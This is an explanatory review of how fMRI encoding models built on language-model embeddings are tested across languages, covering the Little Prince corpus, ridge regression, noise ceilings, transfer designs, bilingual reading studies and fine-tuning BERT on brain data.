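# Testing with brain encoding models whether language-model representations carry across languages

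## How an encoding model is built and applied to another language

A brain encoding model is a regression that predicts a person's brain activity from a numerical description of what that person hears, reads or sees. Language researchers usually measure the activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and take the description from a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. They fit the regression on one part of a recording and test it on another. If it predicts activity in a patch of cortex better than chance, they conclude that some of the information in the description is also present in that patch.

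Most of this work has dealt with a single language, usually English, so it is unclear whether a model that predicts brain responses in one language also does so in another. An English listener and a Chinese listener who follow the same story hear different sounds and different words, often in a different order. If a regression fitted to the English listener's brain responses also predicts the Chinese listener's, the two cases share something, which could be in the language model, the brains or both. For instance, a language model trained on a hundred languages may give a sentence and its translation almost the same numbers, in which case the transfer is partly due to the model. How much a successful transfer proves depends on what the researchers kept the same and what they changed.

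### What the scanner records

fMRI measures blood, and neurons only indirectly. When the neurons in a patch of cortex become more active they use more oxygen, but they also release substances that widen the nearby blood vessels, and the extra blood usually brings more oxygen than the neurons take out. *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging*, a review of the method, traces the signal to this surplus. The scanner picks it up as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal, or BOLD signal. The signal is slow: it peaks about four to five seconds after the event that caused it, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, and a further phase of about ten seconds follows.

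The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, usually several millimetres wide, and returns one number per voxel per scan. A typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels. A scan often takes two seconds, during which a speaker says about six words, as LeBel, Wagner and colleagues note in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (2023). Each image therefore reflects several words, most of them spoken several seconds earlier.

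The areas of the cortex that respond selectively to language are called the language network. They lie in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. To find them in each person, researchers run a short extra scan, called a localizer, and compare responses to intelligible language with responses to material that makes no sense. In 2022 Saima Malik-Moraleda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published brain recordings of native speakers of 45 languages listening to *Alice in Wonderland*. All the languages activated large areas of the left frontal, temporal and parietal cortex, according to Scimex's *From Arabic to Ukrainian*. The same people also did sums and memory tasks. Live Science's *'Universal language network' identified in the brain* quotes Malik-Moraleda saying that the language areas did not respond to the spatial memory task in speakers of any of the 45 languages.

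Two languages could use the same brain tissue but represent meaning in it quite differently, so a shared location doesn't show that they share representations. An encoding model goes further than a map of active areas because it predicts which sentences a voxel should respond to more strongly.

### The Little Prince recordings

Much of the cross-language work relies on one public dataset, which Li, Bhattasali and colleagues (2022) describe in *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus*. They scanned 112 people while each listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in their native language: 49 heard it in English (94 minutes), 35 in Mandarin Chinese (99 minutes) and 28 in French (97 minutes). Each listener heard the book once, in nine runs (unbroken stretches of scanning) of about ten minutes, and the scanner imaged the whole brain every two seconds.

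After each run, the listener answered four multiple-choice questions, 36 in all. The English group got 89.5 percent right on average and the Chinese group 86.4 percent. The experimenters wrote the French group's answers on paper and later could not find them, but they had not noticed anyone doing badly.

The groups differ in more than language. Li and colleagues scanned the English speakers at Cornell University, the Chinese speakers at Jiangsu Normal University and the French speakers at NeuroSpin in France, using a different make of scanner for the French group. French law limits time in the scanner to an hour and a half, so the French listeners heard the book in two sessions. The English and Chinese listeners saw a few of the book's drawings during the first chapter. These differences, and the use of a single children's book, limit what researchers can conclude from the recordings, but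 no comparable dataset has this much of the same story in three languages.

Researchers still use this approach. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) reverses the task, decoding text from brain activity in all six directions among the three languages.

### From words to numbers

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. A static embedding is the same wherever the word occurs, so "cold" has the same embedding whether it refers to the weather or to an illness. A contextual embedding changes with the surrounding text. Current models compute contextual embeddings in a stack of layers, each revising the embeddings from the layer below. The standard version of BERT, a 2018 model that many brain studies use, has 12 layers and represents each word with 768 numbers at each layer. Counting the input to the first layer, each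 word has 13 embeddings, and the researcher has to choose among them.

The results depend on which embeddings are used and which layer they come from. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a podcast. They could identify words from the recorded activity better with contextual embeddings than with static ones. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) compared 36 models on recordings of people reading Dutch sentences. In every model, the middle layers predicted brain activity better than the first or last layer.

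Researchers working across languages can also choose between a unilingual model, trained on text in one language, and a multilingual model, trained on many languages with a single set of parameters. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) applied three unilingual BERTs (English, Chinese and French) and one multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia text in 100 languages, to the Little Prince recordings.

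### Fitting the regression

LeBel and colleagues published a full procedure with code, and Zada and colleagues follow much the same steps. There are about three word embeddings per second but only one scan every two seconds, so the embeddings must first be reduced to one per scan. LeBel and colleagues do this with a smoothing filter, which splits a word on the boundary between two scans equally across both. Simply averaging the words in each two-second window would assign a word just before the boundary wholly to one scan and a word just after it wholly to the next. The filtered embeddings form a table with one row per scan and one column per embedding dimension.

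Next, because the BOLD signal lags behind the words, the researchers make four copies of the table and shift them by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The row for the scan at 30 seconds then holds the embeddings of the words from 28, 26, 24 and 22 seconds. The regression gives each copy its own weights because the shape of the BOLD response varies from voxel to voxel, and separate weights let the regression recover that shape without assuming one in advance (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*).

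Call the finished table $X$ and the recorded series of one voxel $y$. The task is to find a weight for every column such that the weighted sum $Xb$ comes close to $y$. With BERT there are 768 × 4 = 3,072 weights per voxel. The English *Little Prince* lasts 5,632 seconds, or 2,816 scans, and eight of the nine runs give about 2,500. There are more weights than data points. Ordinary least squares, which only minimises the error, then has infinitely many solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and most of them fail on new data. The usual answer is ridge regression:

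$$\hat{b} = \arg\min_b \; \lVert y - Xb \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert b \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. With a single column, the ordinary solution is the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$, and ridge regression adds $\lambda$ to the denominator. If the two sums are 2 and 4, the ordinary weight is 0.5, and with $\lambda = 4$ it shrinks to 0.25. With thousands of overlapping columns, the penalty keeps the regression from giving huge weights with opposite signs to columns that carry nearly the same information. The model fits noise if $\lambda$ is too small, and its predictions vary too little if $\lambda$ is too large. Researchers therefore try a range of values (Zada and colleagues tried 20) and keep the one that predicts best on a part of the training data that they set aside.

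A linear model is used, even though a more flexible one might predict better, because a flexible regression could work out information that is not explicit in the features, as Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues argue in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (2022). Given the pixels of a photograph, for example, it might learn to recognise the objects in it, and its success would then be due to the regression rather than the pixels. A linear model can use only information that is already explicit in the embedding.

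The researchers then take a run that was left out of the regression and multiply its embeddings by the weights to predict the response of every voxel. They correlate the prediction with the recording. Caucheteux and King call this correlation the brain score. Zada and colleagues repeat the procedure nine times, so that each run is the test run once, and average the nine scores. Holding out a whole run is safer than holding out scattered scans, because neighbouring scans resemble each other, so a model can score well on scattered scans partly because it was fitted to their neighbours.

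The correlation between predicted and measured responses does not depend on their overall level or scale, so doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged. This helps when the test listeners were scanned on a different machine with a stronger or weaker signal, but it also means that predictions of the wrong size can still score well.

The chance level for a score has to be estimated from the same kind of data. LeBel and colleagues shuffle the recording in blocks of ten scans, which preserves its smoothness but breaks its connection to the story. They then correlate the shuffled recording with the prediction and repeat this many times. A real score counts only if it stands out from the shuffled scores. Even such a score does not prove a shared mechanism, since fragile methods and overlooked confounds can produce it too, as *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*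 argues.

### The noise ceiling

Brain scores look small, with an average of 0.048 for a middle layer in Caucheteux and King's fMRI data, in large part because the recordings are noisy. A person who hears the same story twice will not produce the same recording, and no model can predict the part that changes. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest score a model could reach given this noise.

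If a voxel has a correlation score of 0.20 and a ceiling of 0.25, the model has reached 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 of the possible correlation. Some papers instead report variance explained, which is the square of the correlation. For the same voxel, the model explains 4 percent of the variance out of a possible 6.25 percent, or 64 percent of what a perfect model could explain. The same result can therefore appear as 0.20, 0.80, 0.04 or 0.64, which makes it easy to compare papers incorrectly.

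The best way to estimate the ceiling is to repeat the test material. LeBel and colleagues played one ten-minute story in each of five sessions. If $r$ is the correlation between the responses in two halves of the repeats, the ceiling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + 1/r}}$$

so halves that correlate at 0.5 give a ceiling of about 0.82. In very noisy voxels the ceiling comes close to zero, and dividing by it can push a poor score above 1. LeBel and colleagues prevent this by never dividing by less than 0.3. Under their rule the voxel above would get 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 instead of 0.80.

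The Little Prince listeners heard the book only once, so the ceiling has to be estimated from other listeners instead of from repeats. Caucheteux and King had the same problem. They predicted each person's responses from everyone else's and got an estimated ceiling of 0.060 for fMRI. The model scored 0.048, which is again 0.80 of the ceiling. For magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, the model scored 0.041 against an estimated ceiling of 0.020. A model cannot really score twice the maximum, but the estimated ceiling can be too low because it counts only what people have in common and comes from an imperfect regression.

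### What stands in the way of a second language

Suppose the English model works. A researcher who wants to use it on Chinese runs into three obstacles.

The embedding spaces differ. Two unilingual models start from random numbers and learn separately, so column 12 of the English model has no relation to column 12 of the Chinese one, and weights for the one are meaningless for the other. A multilingual model avoids the difficulty, because every language passes through the same parameters. The alternative is to learn a rotation. Let $A$ hold the Chinese embeddings of a set of sentences, one row per sentence, and $B$ the English embeddings of their translations. The Procrustes method finds the matrix $R$ that minimises

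$$\lVert AR - B \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I$$

The condition on the right means that $R$ can rotate or mirror the space but not stretch it, so all distances between sentences stay the same. A match after rotation therefore shows that the pattern of distances, which researchers call the representational geometry, was already similar in the two models. An unrestricted linear map could also stretch one space to fit the other, so a match would be weaker evidence. Even a rotation in 768 dimensions has almost 300,000 free parameters, so Zada and colleagues learned theirs on half of their sentences and measured the match on the other half.

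The recordings also differ in timing. The Chinese audiobook runs more than five minutes longer than the English one, and the words within a sentence come in a different order. Li and colleagues warn that no one can line up the same words in time across the three recordings. Sentences are easier to align. Zada and colleagues split long sentences and joined short ones by hand in the three transcripts until they had 1,649 units with the same meaning in every language. They then averaged all the scans within each unit, which gave every listener a series of 1,649 numbers per voxel that can be compared across languages. Averaging removes any difference in how a response unfolds within a sentence. A unit lasts about three and a half seconds on average in English, less than two scans, so the blood response to one sentence also spills into the next. This does less harm than it might, because the sentences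 come in the same order in all three languages and the spill is similar in each.

Except in bilinguals, testing a new language means testing new people, whose brains differ. Nastase's *Open reviews* (2025), which contains a long review of a 21-language study, calls this a source of tension in the whole approach, because no voxel in one brain has an obvious functional counterpart in another, least of all in the language network. (Nastase is also a co-author of Zada and colleagues' paper.) Voxelwise modellers normally avoid the problem by analysing each person separately. They cannot do this across languages, and have settled on two main remedies.

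One approach is to warp all the brains onto a common template and average their recordings. Data from 35 Chinese listeners then become one recording, with much of the individual noise cancelled out. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* describes an "average subject" of this kind for each language, built from the Little Prince recordings. Because the average is less noisy, scores against it tend to be higher than scores against single people, so the two are not comparable. Averaging also blurs areas whose location varies slightly from person to person.

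The other remedy is to locate the language network in each person with a localizer and average within it. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025) does this, averaging the responses over voxels, regions and participants into a single series per language. Nastase is concerned that the localizer, which was in English for everyone, may favour voxels that respond to several languages, which would bias the result towards finding shared responses. Nastase suspects, though, that localizers in the other languages would find much the same areas. Nastase's other concern is that a single series for the whole network hides any difference between its regions.

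One less common solution is to train a converter that maps one person's responses onto another's. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes converters fitted on silent films, which speakers of any two languages could watch. Another less common solution is to scan bilingual people in both of their languages, so that both languages are compared in the same brain. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) summarises work of this kind on English-Chinese readers.

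### Three designs

Cross-language transfer is any test in which researchers fit an encoding model with one language and score it with another. The term covers three designs that test different things. All three start with weights fitted to English text and English listeners' brain responses, but they differ in the language of the embeddings and in whose brain responses the model then predicts.

| Test | Embeddings at test | Weights | Measured responses | What it requires |
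|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | English | English | English listeners | A held-out run |
| Prediction transfer | English | English | Chinese listeners | The same content in both languages |
| Weight transfer | Chinese | English | Chinese listeners | A common embedding space |
| Input swap | Chinese translation | English | English listeners | A common embedding space and a translation |

In prediction transfer, the main test used by Zada and colleagues, researchers predict the response to the English text and compare it with the responses of Chinese listeners to the same passage. The calculation never uses the Chinese text, so it works with a unilingual model and needs no rotation. It does need the sentence averaging, because the predicted and measured responses must line up point by point. A success shows that the part of the response that English embeddings can predict recurs in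 Chinese listeners at the same places in the story. It does not show that a Chinese language model has anything in common with an English one. Loudness, the pace of speech and other things that recur at the same places could also raise the score, so Zada and colleagues removed the effects of word rate, syllable rate, sound energy, sudden changes in sound, head movement and sentence length from the Chinese average before comparing it with the prediction.

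In weight transfer, weights fitted on English data are applied to embeddings of the Chinese text to predict the responses of Chinese listeners. Timing is no longer an obstacle, because the Chinese embeddings already follow the Chinese audio. The two groups don't need to have heard the same story, so the design suits many languages at once. De Varda and colleagues fitted their model on all the languages but one and tested it on the one left out. If the story is the same, though, the section used for testing must be left out of the training data in every language, or the model will be tested on sentences whose translations it has already seen. Success means that the language model gives Chinese and English sentences comparable embeddings and that brain responses relate to those embeddings in comparable ways in both groups. If the test fails, either of these may be false.

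In an input swap, researchers keep an English listener's encoding weights and recorded brain responses, but at test they replace the embeddings of the English text with those of a translation the listener never heard. Zada and colleagues did this with 57 other languages, using GPT-4o to translate the English transcript into 55 of them. Because the brain data stay the same, any drop in the score comes from the language model and the translation. A swap to German, for example, can measure how close German and English are in multilingual BERT on the features that help predict an English listener's brain responses, but it provides no information about German speakers.

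In a small example of weight transfer, embeddings have only two numbers and one voxel has English weights of 0.8 and −0.3. Chinese listeners hear three sentences, which a multilingual model embeds as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The English weights then predict responses of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5. If the measured responses are 0.9, −0.1 and 0.2, both series have a mean of one third. Subtracting it leaves 0.467, −0.633 and 0.167 for the predictions and 0.567, −0.433 and −0.133 for the responses. The products of these paired values add up to 0.517. Dividing by 0.584, the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, gives a correlation of about 0.89.

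The other two designs also need English data. Suppose the English versions of the sentences have the embeddings (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (1, 0.8), and the English listeners respond with 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6. The English predictions are 0.66, −0.11 and 0.56. They correlate at 0.95 with the English responses, which is the ordinary score, and at 0.81 with the Chinese responses, which is the prediction-transfer score. The input swap correlates the predictions from the Chinese embeddings with the English responses and gives 0.90. Three sentences are far too few to prove anything, but the four scores differ even though they all use the same weights.

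The same example shows why the embedding space matters. Suppose a separately trained Chinese model had learned the same two features but stored them in the opposite order, so that the sentences became (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The embeddings would contain the same information, but the English weights would predict −0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, and the correlation with the Chinese responses would fall from 0.89 to almost exactly −1. A Procrustes fit on a few translated sentences would undo the swap.

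The score within one language is the obvious baseline for a transfer score, but it can mislead. Nastase points out in a review that a within-language score may come from the same people the model was fitted on, whereas an across-language score always comes from different people. Part of the drop between the two would then have nothing to do with language. Zada and colleagues avoid this by scoring each English listener's predictions against the average of the other English listeners, so that both comparisons go from one brain to other brains. A model fitted on all the remaining languages also has far more, and more varied, training data than a model fitted on one, which could raise the score across languages for reasons unrelated to what the languages share.

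## Early tests and bilingual readers

In the oldest of these experiments, *Not Lost in Translation* (2012), Christopher Honey, Uri Hasson and colleagues played a real-life story to Russian speakers in Russian and to English speakers in translation. They kept the story's content in the translation but tried to avoid copying the structure of the Russian sentences. They used intersubject correlation rather than embeddings and regression, correlating one listener's response in a small brain area over the whole story with other listeners' responses in the same area. Scanner noise and stray thoughts don't recur from one person to the next, so a correlation between people has to come from the story.

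Agreement between listeners' brain responses could come from the sound of the story or from its meaning. To separate the two, Honey and colleagues also played the Russian recording to people who knew no Russian. These listeners could not follow the story, so any agreement between their responses and those of Russian speakers reflects sound. The two groups' responses agreed in the early auditory cortex, where the processing of sound begins. English and Russian speakers who each heard the story in their own language shared the events but not the sounds. Their responses agreed in an area that starts just outside the early auditory cortex and extends through the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes. This agreement was nearly as strong as the agreement among speakers of the same language.

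Intersubject correlation does not identify what the groups shared, since word meanings, the plot or a rise in attention at the same dramatic moment would all produce it. An encoding model is more specific because the researcher chooses which description of the story goes into the regression. Zada and colleagues, including Hasson, later used encoding models for the same kind of comparison.

In *Commonality of neural representations of sentences across languages*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2017), from Marcel Just's group at Carnegie Mellon University, fitted a model to English speakers reading English sentences and used it to predict the brain responses of Portuguese speakers reading Portuguese. The researchers described each concept by hand with 42 features, such as whether it involved a person, a place or a physical action, and added six markers for its role in the sentence, such as agent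 or action. They used no embeddings. Hand-coding avoids the problem of separate embedding spaces because "person" is the same feature in both languages, but it limits the model to distinctions that the researchers thought of.

Fifteen native Portuguese speakers read 60 sentences that were new to the model. Medindia's *Brain reads sentences the same way in all languages* gives the accuracy as 67 percent. This is a rank accuracy, the usual measure in this group's work. The model ranks all 60 sentences by how well their predicted activity matches the recording, and the score depends on how high the right one comes. Guessing gives 50 percent. A score of 67 percent puts the right sentence about twentieth out of 60, which is reliably better than chance but far from identifying the exact sentence. The model tended to confuse sentences that described similar events. According to Carnegie Mellon University,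 the activation patterns fell into four groups (people, places, actions and feelings) that were very similar in the two languages.

Eight of the fifteen also spoke English, and the model did no better for them than for the seven who did not. With groups this small, a modest difference could go unnoticed, but the result matters because most later experiments used only bilinguals.

In a second study, *Commonalities and differences in the neural representations of English, Portuguese, and Mandarin*, the group added Mandarin (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2017). They trained a classifier on either one language or two, using the same amount of data, and tested it on a third. The two-language classifier was more accurate for every pair of training languages, but only for abstract subjects such as social interaction and mental activity. Training on several languages can therefore raise a transfer score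 even without extra data, perhaps because the classifier can no longer rely on patterns specific to one language.

Other researchers worked with single words and tested bilinguals, training a classifier to tell words apart from brain activity in one language and testing it on their translations. Augusto Buchweitz and colleagues did this successfully in 2012 with nouns in Portuguese and English, as did João Correia and colleagues in 2014 with four spoken animal names in Dutch and English, such as "paard" and "horse". Correia's group could tell words apart within one language in many parts of the cortex, but across languages only in a few small clusters, including one in the left anterior temporal lobe. Van de Putte and colleagues (2018), in *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations*, compared three tasks in Dutch-French bilinguals and found that classifiers transferred between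 languages in different areas for each task. When people named pictures, these areas were at the back and underside of the brain, where seeing the same picture in both languages may have helped. When people read words, the areas also included frontal and motor regions. *Neurocognitive mechanisms supporting the generalization of concepts across languages* found that classifiers could decode a word's category within each language when readers processed the words shallowly, but generalised to the other language only when they processed them more deeply.

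These classifiers tell apart a handful of words or categories. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Common Neural System for Sentence and Picture Comprehension Across Languages*, used sentences instead. They asked 32 Chinese-Japanese bilinguals whether two consecutive sentences described the same event, trained a classifier to recover the answer in one language, then applied it to the other. This classifier still makes only one yes-or-no distinction, whereas an encoding model fitted to stories covers thousands of words at once.

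### The same readers in Chinese and English

Catherine Chen, Jack Gallant, Fatma Deniz and colleagues scanned the same people in both languages and fitted encoding models for each language. They released the study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, according to Denizens Lab's *Bilingual Reading fMRI Dataset*. Other researchers now use the recordings in that dataset for decoding. The fullest account of the study is a chapter of Chen's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Modeling the Structure of the Human Semantic System*.

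There were six readers, one of them an author of the study. All were native speakers of Mandarin who began learning English between the ages of 2 and 11 and had lived for at least five years in an English-speaking country. They read eleven autobiographical stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, an American storytelling programme, first told in English and then put into Chinese by professional translators. The words appeared one at a time in the middle of the screen, each for as long as it lasted in a spoken version. For the Chinese, a voice actor read the translation aloud to supply the timing. Each person read for more than two hours in each language. The researchers fitted the models on ten stories and tested them on the eleventh, which the participants read four times per language so that the noise ceiling could come from real repeats. (One person read it only twice in Chinese.)

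Chen represented each word with fastText, a static embedding of 300 numbers, using English and Chinese versions aligned by a rotation. The two spaces differ slightly in shape, so "table" and its Chinese equivalent end up near each other but not at the same point.

Before modeling meaning, Chen removed the part of the brain responses that simpler properties of the text could explain. A first regression predicted the responses from seven sets of features, including the movement on the screen, the number of words, the speech sounds the words represent and how much the written words overlap in shape. Chen subtracted these predictions and fitted the fastText model to what was left. This procedure is conservative because when a simple feature correlates with a meaning, the response that both could explain is attributed to the simple feature.

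The score was the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is the recorded response, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean response. Unlike a correlation, $R^2$ falls if the predictions have the right shape but the wrong size, and it drops below zero if they do worse than simply guessing the mean. That makes it a stricter test of weights from another language.

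In both languages, the models predicted brain responses best in the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex on both sides. The match was weaker voxel by voxel, with each person's English and Chinese accuracy maps correlating at between 0.19 and 0.49. Predictions were more accurate in Chinese for every participant. The noise ceiling was not lower in English, so poor recordings or inattentive reading are unlikely to explain the difference. Chen suggests that when people read in a second language, more of the brain's response reflects other processes, such as control, and a smaller share reflects word meaning.

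In the central test, weight transfer, Chen applied each voxel's English weights to the Chinese embeddings of the test story, and the Chinese weights to the English embeddings. In all six readers, the models predicted responses to the other language throughout the areas where they predicted responses within a language. Chen presents these scores as maps of the cortex and gives no average, so it is hard to say how much less accurate the models were across languages than within one.

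A second analysis compared voxels' weights, which describe the kinds of words that raise each voxel's response. Chen used the weights to group the voxels into five clusters, for words about family, communication, thinking, places, and numbers and names. The researchers stopped at five because more clusters hardly improved predictions for held-out data. They then assigned every point on the cortex to a cluster twice, once from its English weights and once from its Chinese weights. For the group average, the two assignments agreed at 81 percent of the points that the models predicted well. For single readers, agreement ranged from 71 to 87 percent. If the five clusters were equally common and the assignments unrelated, they would agree 20 percent of the time. The threshold for "well predicted" was low, at 1 percent of the variance in each language. Comparing clusters is also a coarse test,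 because a voxel can stay in the "places" cluster and still prefer somewhat different words in each language.

### How tuning shifts between the languages

Chen went on to measure those differences. For each voxel, the semantic tuning shift is the difference between its two sets of weights after each has been scaled to length one:

$$s = \frac{\beta_{en}}{\lVert \beta_{en} \rVert} - \frac{\beta_{zh}}{\lVert \beta_{zh} \rVert}$$

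Suppose the embedding had only two dimensions, one for numbers and one for actions, and a voxel had English weights of (3, 4) and Chinese weights of (8, 6). Dividing each set by its length, 5 for English and 10 for Chinese, gives scaled weights of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the shift from Chinese to English is (−0.2, 0.2). The voxel responds to both kinds of word in both languages, but leans more towards actions in English. Scaling removes the difference in overall size between the Chinese weights and the smaller English ones.

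Any two sets of weights from noisy data will differ a little, so a shift in one voxel is not meaningful by itself. Chen looked for a pattern across voxels with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. The researchers computed this direction from five readers, measured how much of the shift it explained in the sixth, and repeated this with each reader held out in turn. This direction reliably explained more than the comparison directions did. Words for numbers and collections, such as "three" and "both", are at one end of the direction, and words for actions and relationships, such as "leave" and "boyfriend", are at the other.

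In English, relative to Chinese, the tuning of voxels for family, communication and thinking shifted towards actions, and the tuning of voxels for places and numbers shifted towards numbers. One voxel in the frontal cortex belonged to the thinking cluster in both languages, but it was tuned more to words like "know" in English and words like "really" in Chinese. A parietal voxel tuned to places leaned towards "four" in English and "moving" in Chinese. The Gallant Lab summary describes meaning in the bilingual brain as "shared across languages but modulated by each language", and these shifts are the modulation.

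A pattern like this can arise by chance. If English weights are noisy and a researcher sorts voxels by them, the number cluster will include some voxels whose English weights lean towards numbers only by luck. Their Chinese weights will lean less, so the comparison will show a "shift" towards numbers in English. Sorting by Chinese weights should then reverse the result. When Chen sorted by Chinese weights, the shifts kept their direction in every cluster except one in one reader, which showed no clear shift.

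The tuning shift might also come from the embeddings, since English and Chinese fastText do not line up perfectly. Chen subtracted the embedding of each English word from that of its Chinese counterpart to find the main directions of misalignment, and these explained much less of the tuning shift than the direction found in the brain data. Chen also repeated the analysis with the ninth layer of multilingual BERT, which differs from fastText in its training and architecture. The main direction again ran from numbers to actions, but the clusters were less tidy, and one of the five contained miscellaneous adjectives.

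Agreement between readers is weaker than the summary suggests. Chen held out two of the six readers and did not look at their data until the analysis was final. When the researchers compared each reader's map of shifts with the map from the other five, one of the two held-out readers did not agree with the others on the voxels expected to shift towards numbers. With multilingual BERT, two readers did not agree with the others on the voxels expected to shift the other way.

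Some of the difference in weights between English and Chinese could come from the fitting. Ridge regression shrinks some directions of the embedding more than others, and it usually shrinks harder where prediction is worse, as it was in English. Chen's comparison with the main directions of tuning within each language is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation but does not settle the question. The larger problem is that Chinese was the first language of all six readers and English the second, so the shifts may come from differences between English and Chinese or from reading in any second language. Testing native English speakers who had learned Chinese would distinguish the two, because shifts caused by reading in a second language should reverse in them.

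### What testing within one person controls for

Scanning the same person twice removes the need to match one brain to another. It also keeps the shape of the blood response, the person's knowledge of the world and the scanner the same. Chen argues that earlier studies, including the one by Honey and colleagues, may have overstated the differences between languages because they compared different people.

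Researchers can also use this design to vary something other than the language. In another chapter, Chen analysed recordings of people who read and listened to the same English stories. Areas that follow short stretches of text and areas that follow long ones were in much the same places for reading and listening, so it is more reasonable to compare Chen's readers with the listeners in other experiments. Tang (2023), in *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers*, transferred models between stories and material without speech, such as film scenes. The embeddings came from a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on text and images together, so that a concept gets similar numbers in words and in pictures. Tang found that these embeddings aligned better between words and pictures than embeddings from networks trained on language or vision alone.

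A limitation of the design is that all the participants are bilingual, and bilingual people may represent meaning differently from people who know only one language. Chen cites evidence that learning a second language can reorganise categories in the first. If someone learns English words largely through their Chinese equivalents, each pair of words will share a representation in that person's brain, but it does not follow that monolingual English and Chinese speakers share one.

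A bilingual's two languages may also be active at the same time. *Lexical Representations of the Native and Second Languages During L2 Word Reading* (2026) describes Chinese-English bilinguals who read English words in the scanner. Their brain activity carried information about the words of both languages, and the Chinese information was clearer when the task depended on meaning. Chen's readers were following a story, which also depends on meaning, so some of the brain activity that a Chinese model predicts while they read English could come from their Chinese. They also read every story in both languages, and the test story up to eight times, so some of the response shared across languages may come from memory. Chen balanced the order of the languages, which prevents memory from favouring one of them but does not remove its effect.

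How much two languages share may also depend on which two they are. *Neural Assimilation and Accommodation in Trilinguals* (2026) reports that in people who knew Chinese, English and Japanese, response patterns for Chinese resembled those for English more than those for Japanese in regions including the right prefrontal cortex, even though Japanese borrows many of its written characters from Chinese. Neither the age at which people learned the languages nor their proficiency accounted for the similarity.

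Evidence from people who speak only one language has to come from comparing different people, such as Honey and colleagues' listeners and the seven Portuguese speakers without English. Studies of bilingual people give more precise evidence about single voxels and even single neurons, which Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* reports on.

### Training language models on bilingual brain data

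The studies described so far either use no language model or use one as a fixed description of the text. Anuja Negi, working with Deniz, instead used Chen's recordings to change the model. If a bilingual's brain holds meaning in a form common to both languages, training a model to predict that brain's activity might improve the model in both.

In a first, short paper, Negi, Oota and Deniz (2025), *Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models*, the researchers started with an English BERT and a Chinese BERT. They fed each the text of seven stories in its own language, passed the last layer's output through a step that matches it to the timing of the scans, and added a linear layer that predicts the response of every voxel. They then adjusted all the weights of the model, not just the new layer, to improve the predictions. This is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished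 model on new data. For scan $i$, the quantity to minimise has the form

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat{y}_i, y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat{y}_i, y_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how alike two patterns of activity are and $\tau$ is a constant. The value is small when the predicted pattern resembles the recorded pattern for the same scan more than it resembles those for other scans. The researchers trained a separate model for each reader and each language.

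They then tested the models on standard language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. There were ten scores for English and seven for Chinese. Negi and colleagues report improvement on 9 of 10 English scores for the English model and 6 of 7 Chinese scores for the Chinese model. Across languages they report 7 of 10 English scores for the Chinese model and 4 of 7 Chinese scores for the English one. These counts include ties. Counting them separately, and averaging the changes, gives a different picture:

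| Fine-tuned model | Tested in | Better | Equal | Worse | Average change (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | English | 9 | 0 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Chinese BERT | Chinese | 4 | 2 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Chinese BERT | English | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.0 |
| English BERT | Chinese | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.3 |

The gains in the other language average about zero, though the average is crude because the tasks do not all use the same kind of score. Most changes on individual tasks are below one point. The largest gain was 2.4 points, for the English model on English grammaticality, and the largest loss was 2.5 points, for the Chinese model on an English test of whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives one figure per task and does not show how much scores vary between training runs. On one Chinese task, which asks for the missing idiom in a passage, all four models scored exactly 10.66,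 about what guessing among ten options would give, and Negi and colleagues count this as an equal-or-better result each time.

The starting models, though called monolingual, also had some ability in the other language. Before any training on brain data, the Chinese BERT scored 85 percent on judging the tone of English film reviews. The researchers also found that fine-tuning did not change how well the models predicted brain responses, either in the reader whose data they had used or in other readers. They took this as a sign that the training had not overfitted to one brain.

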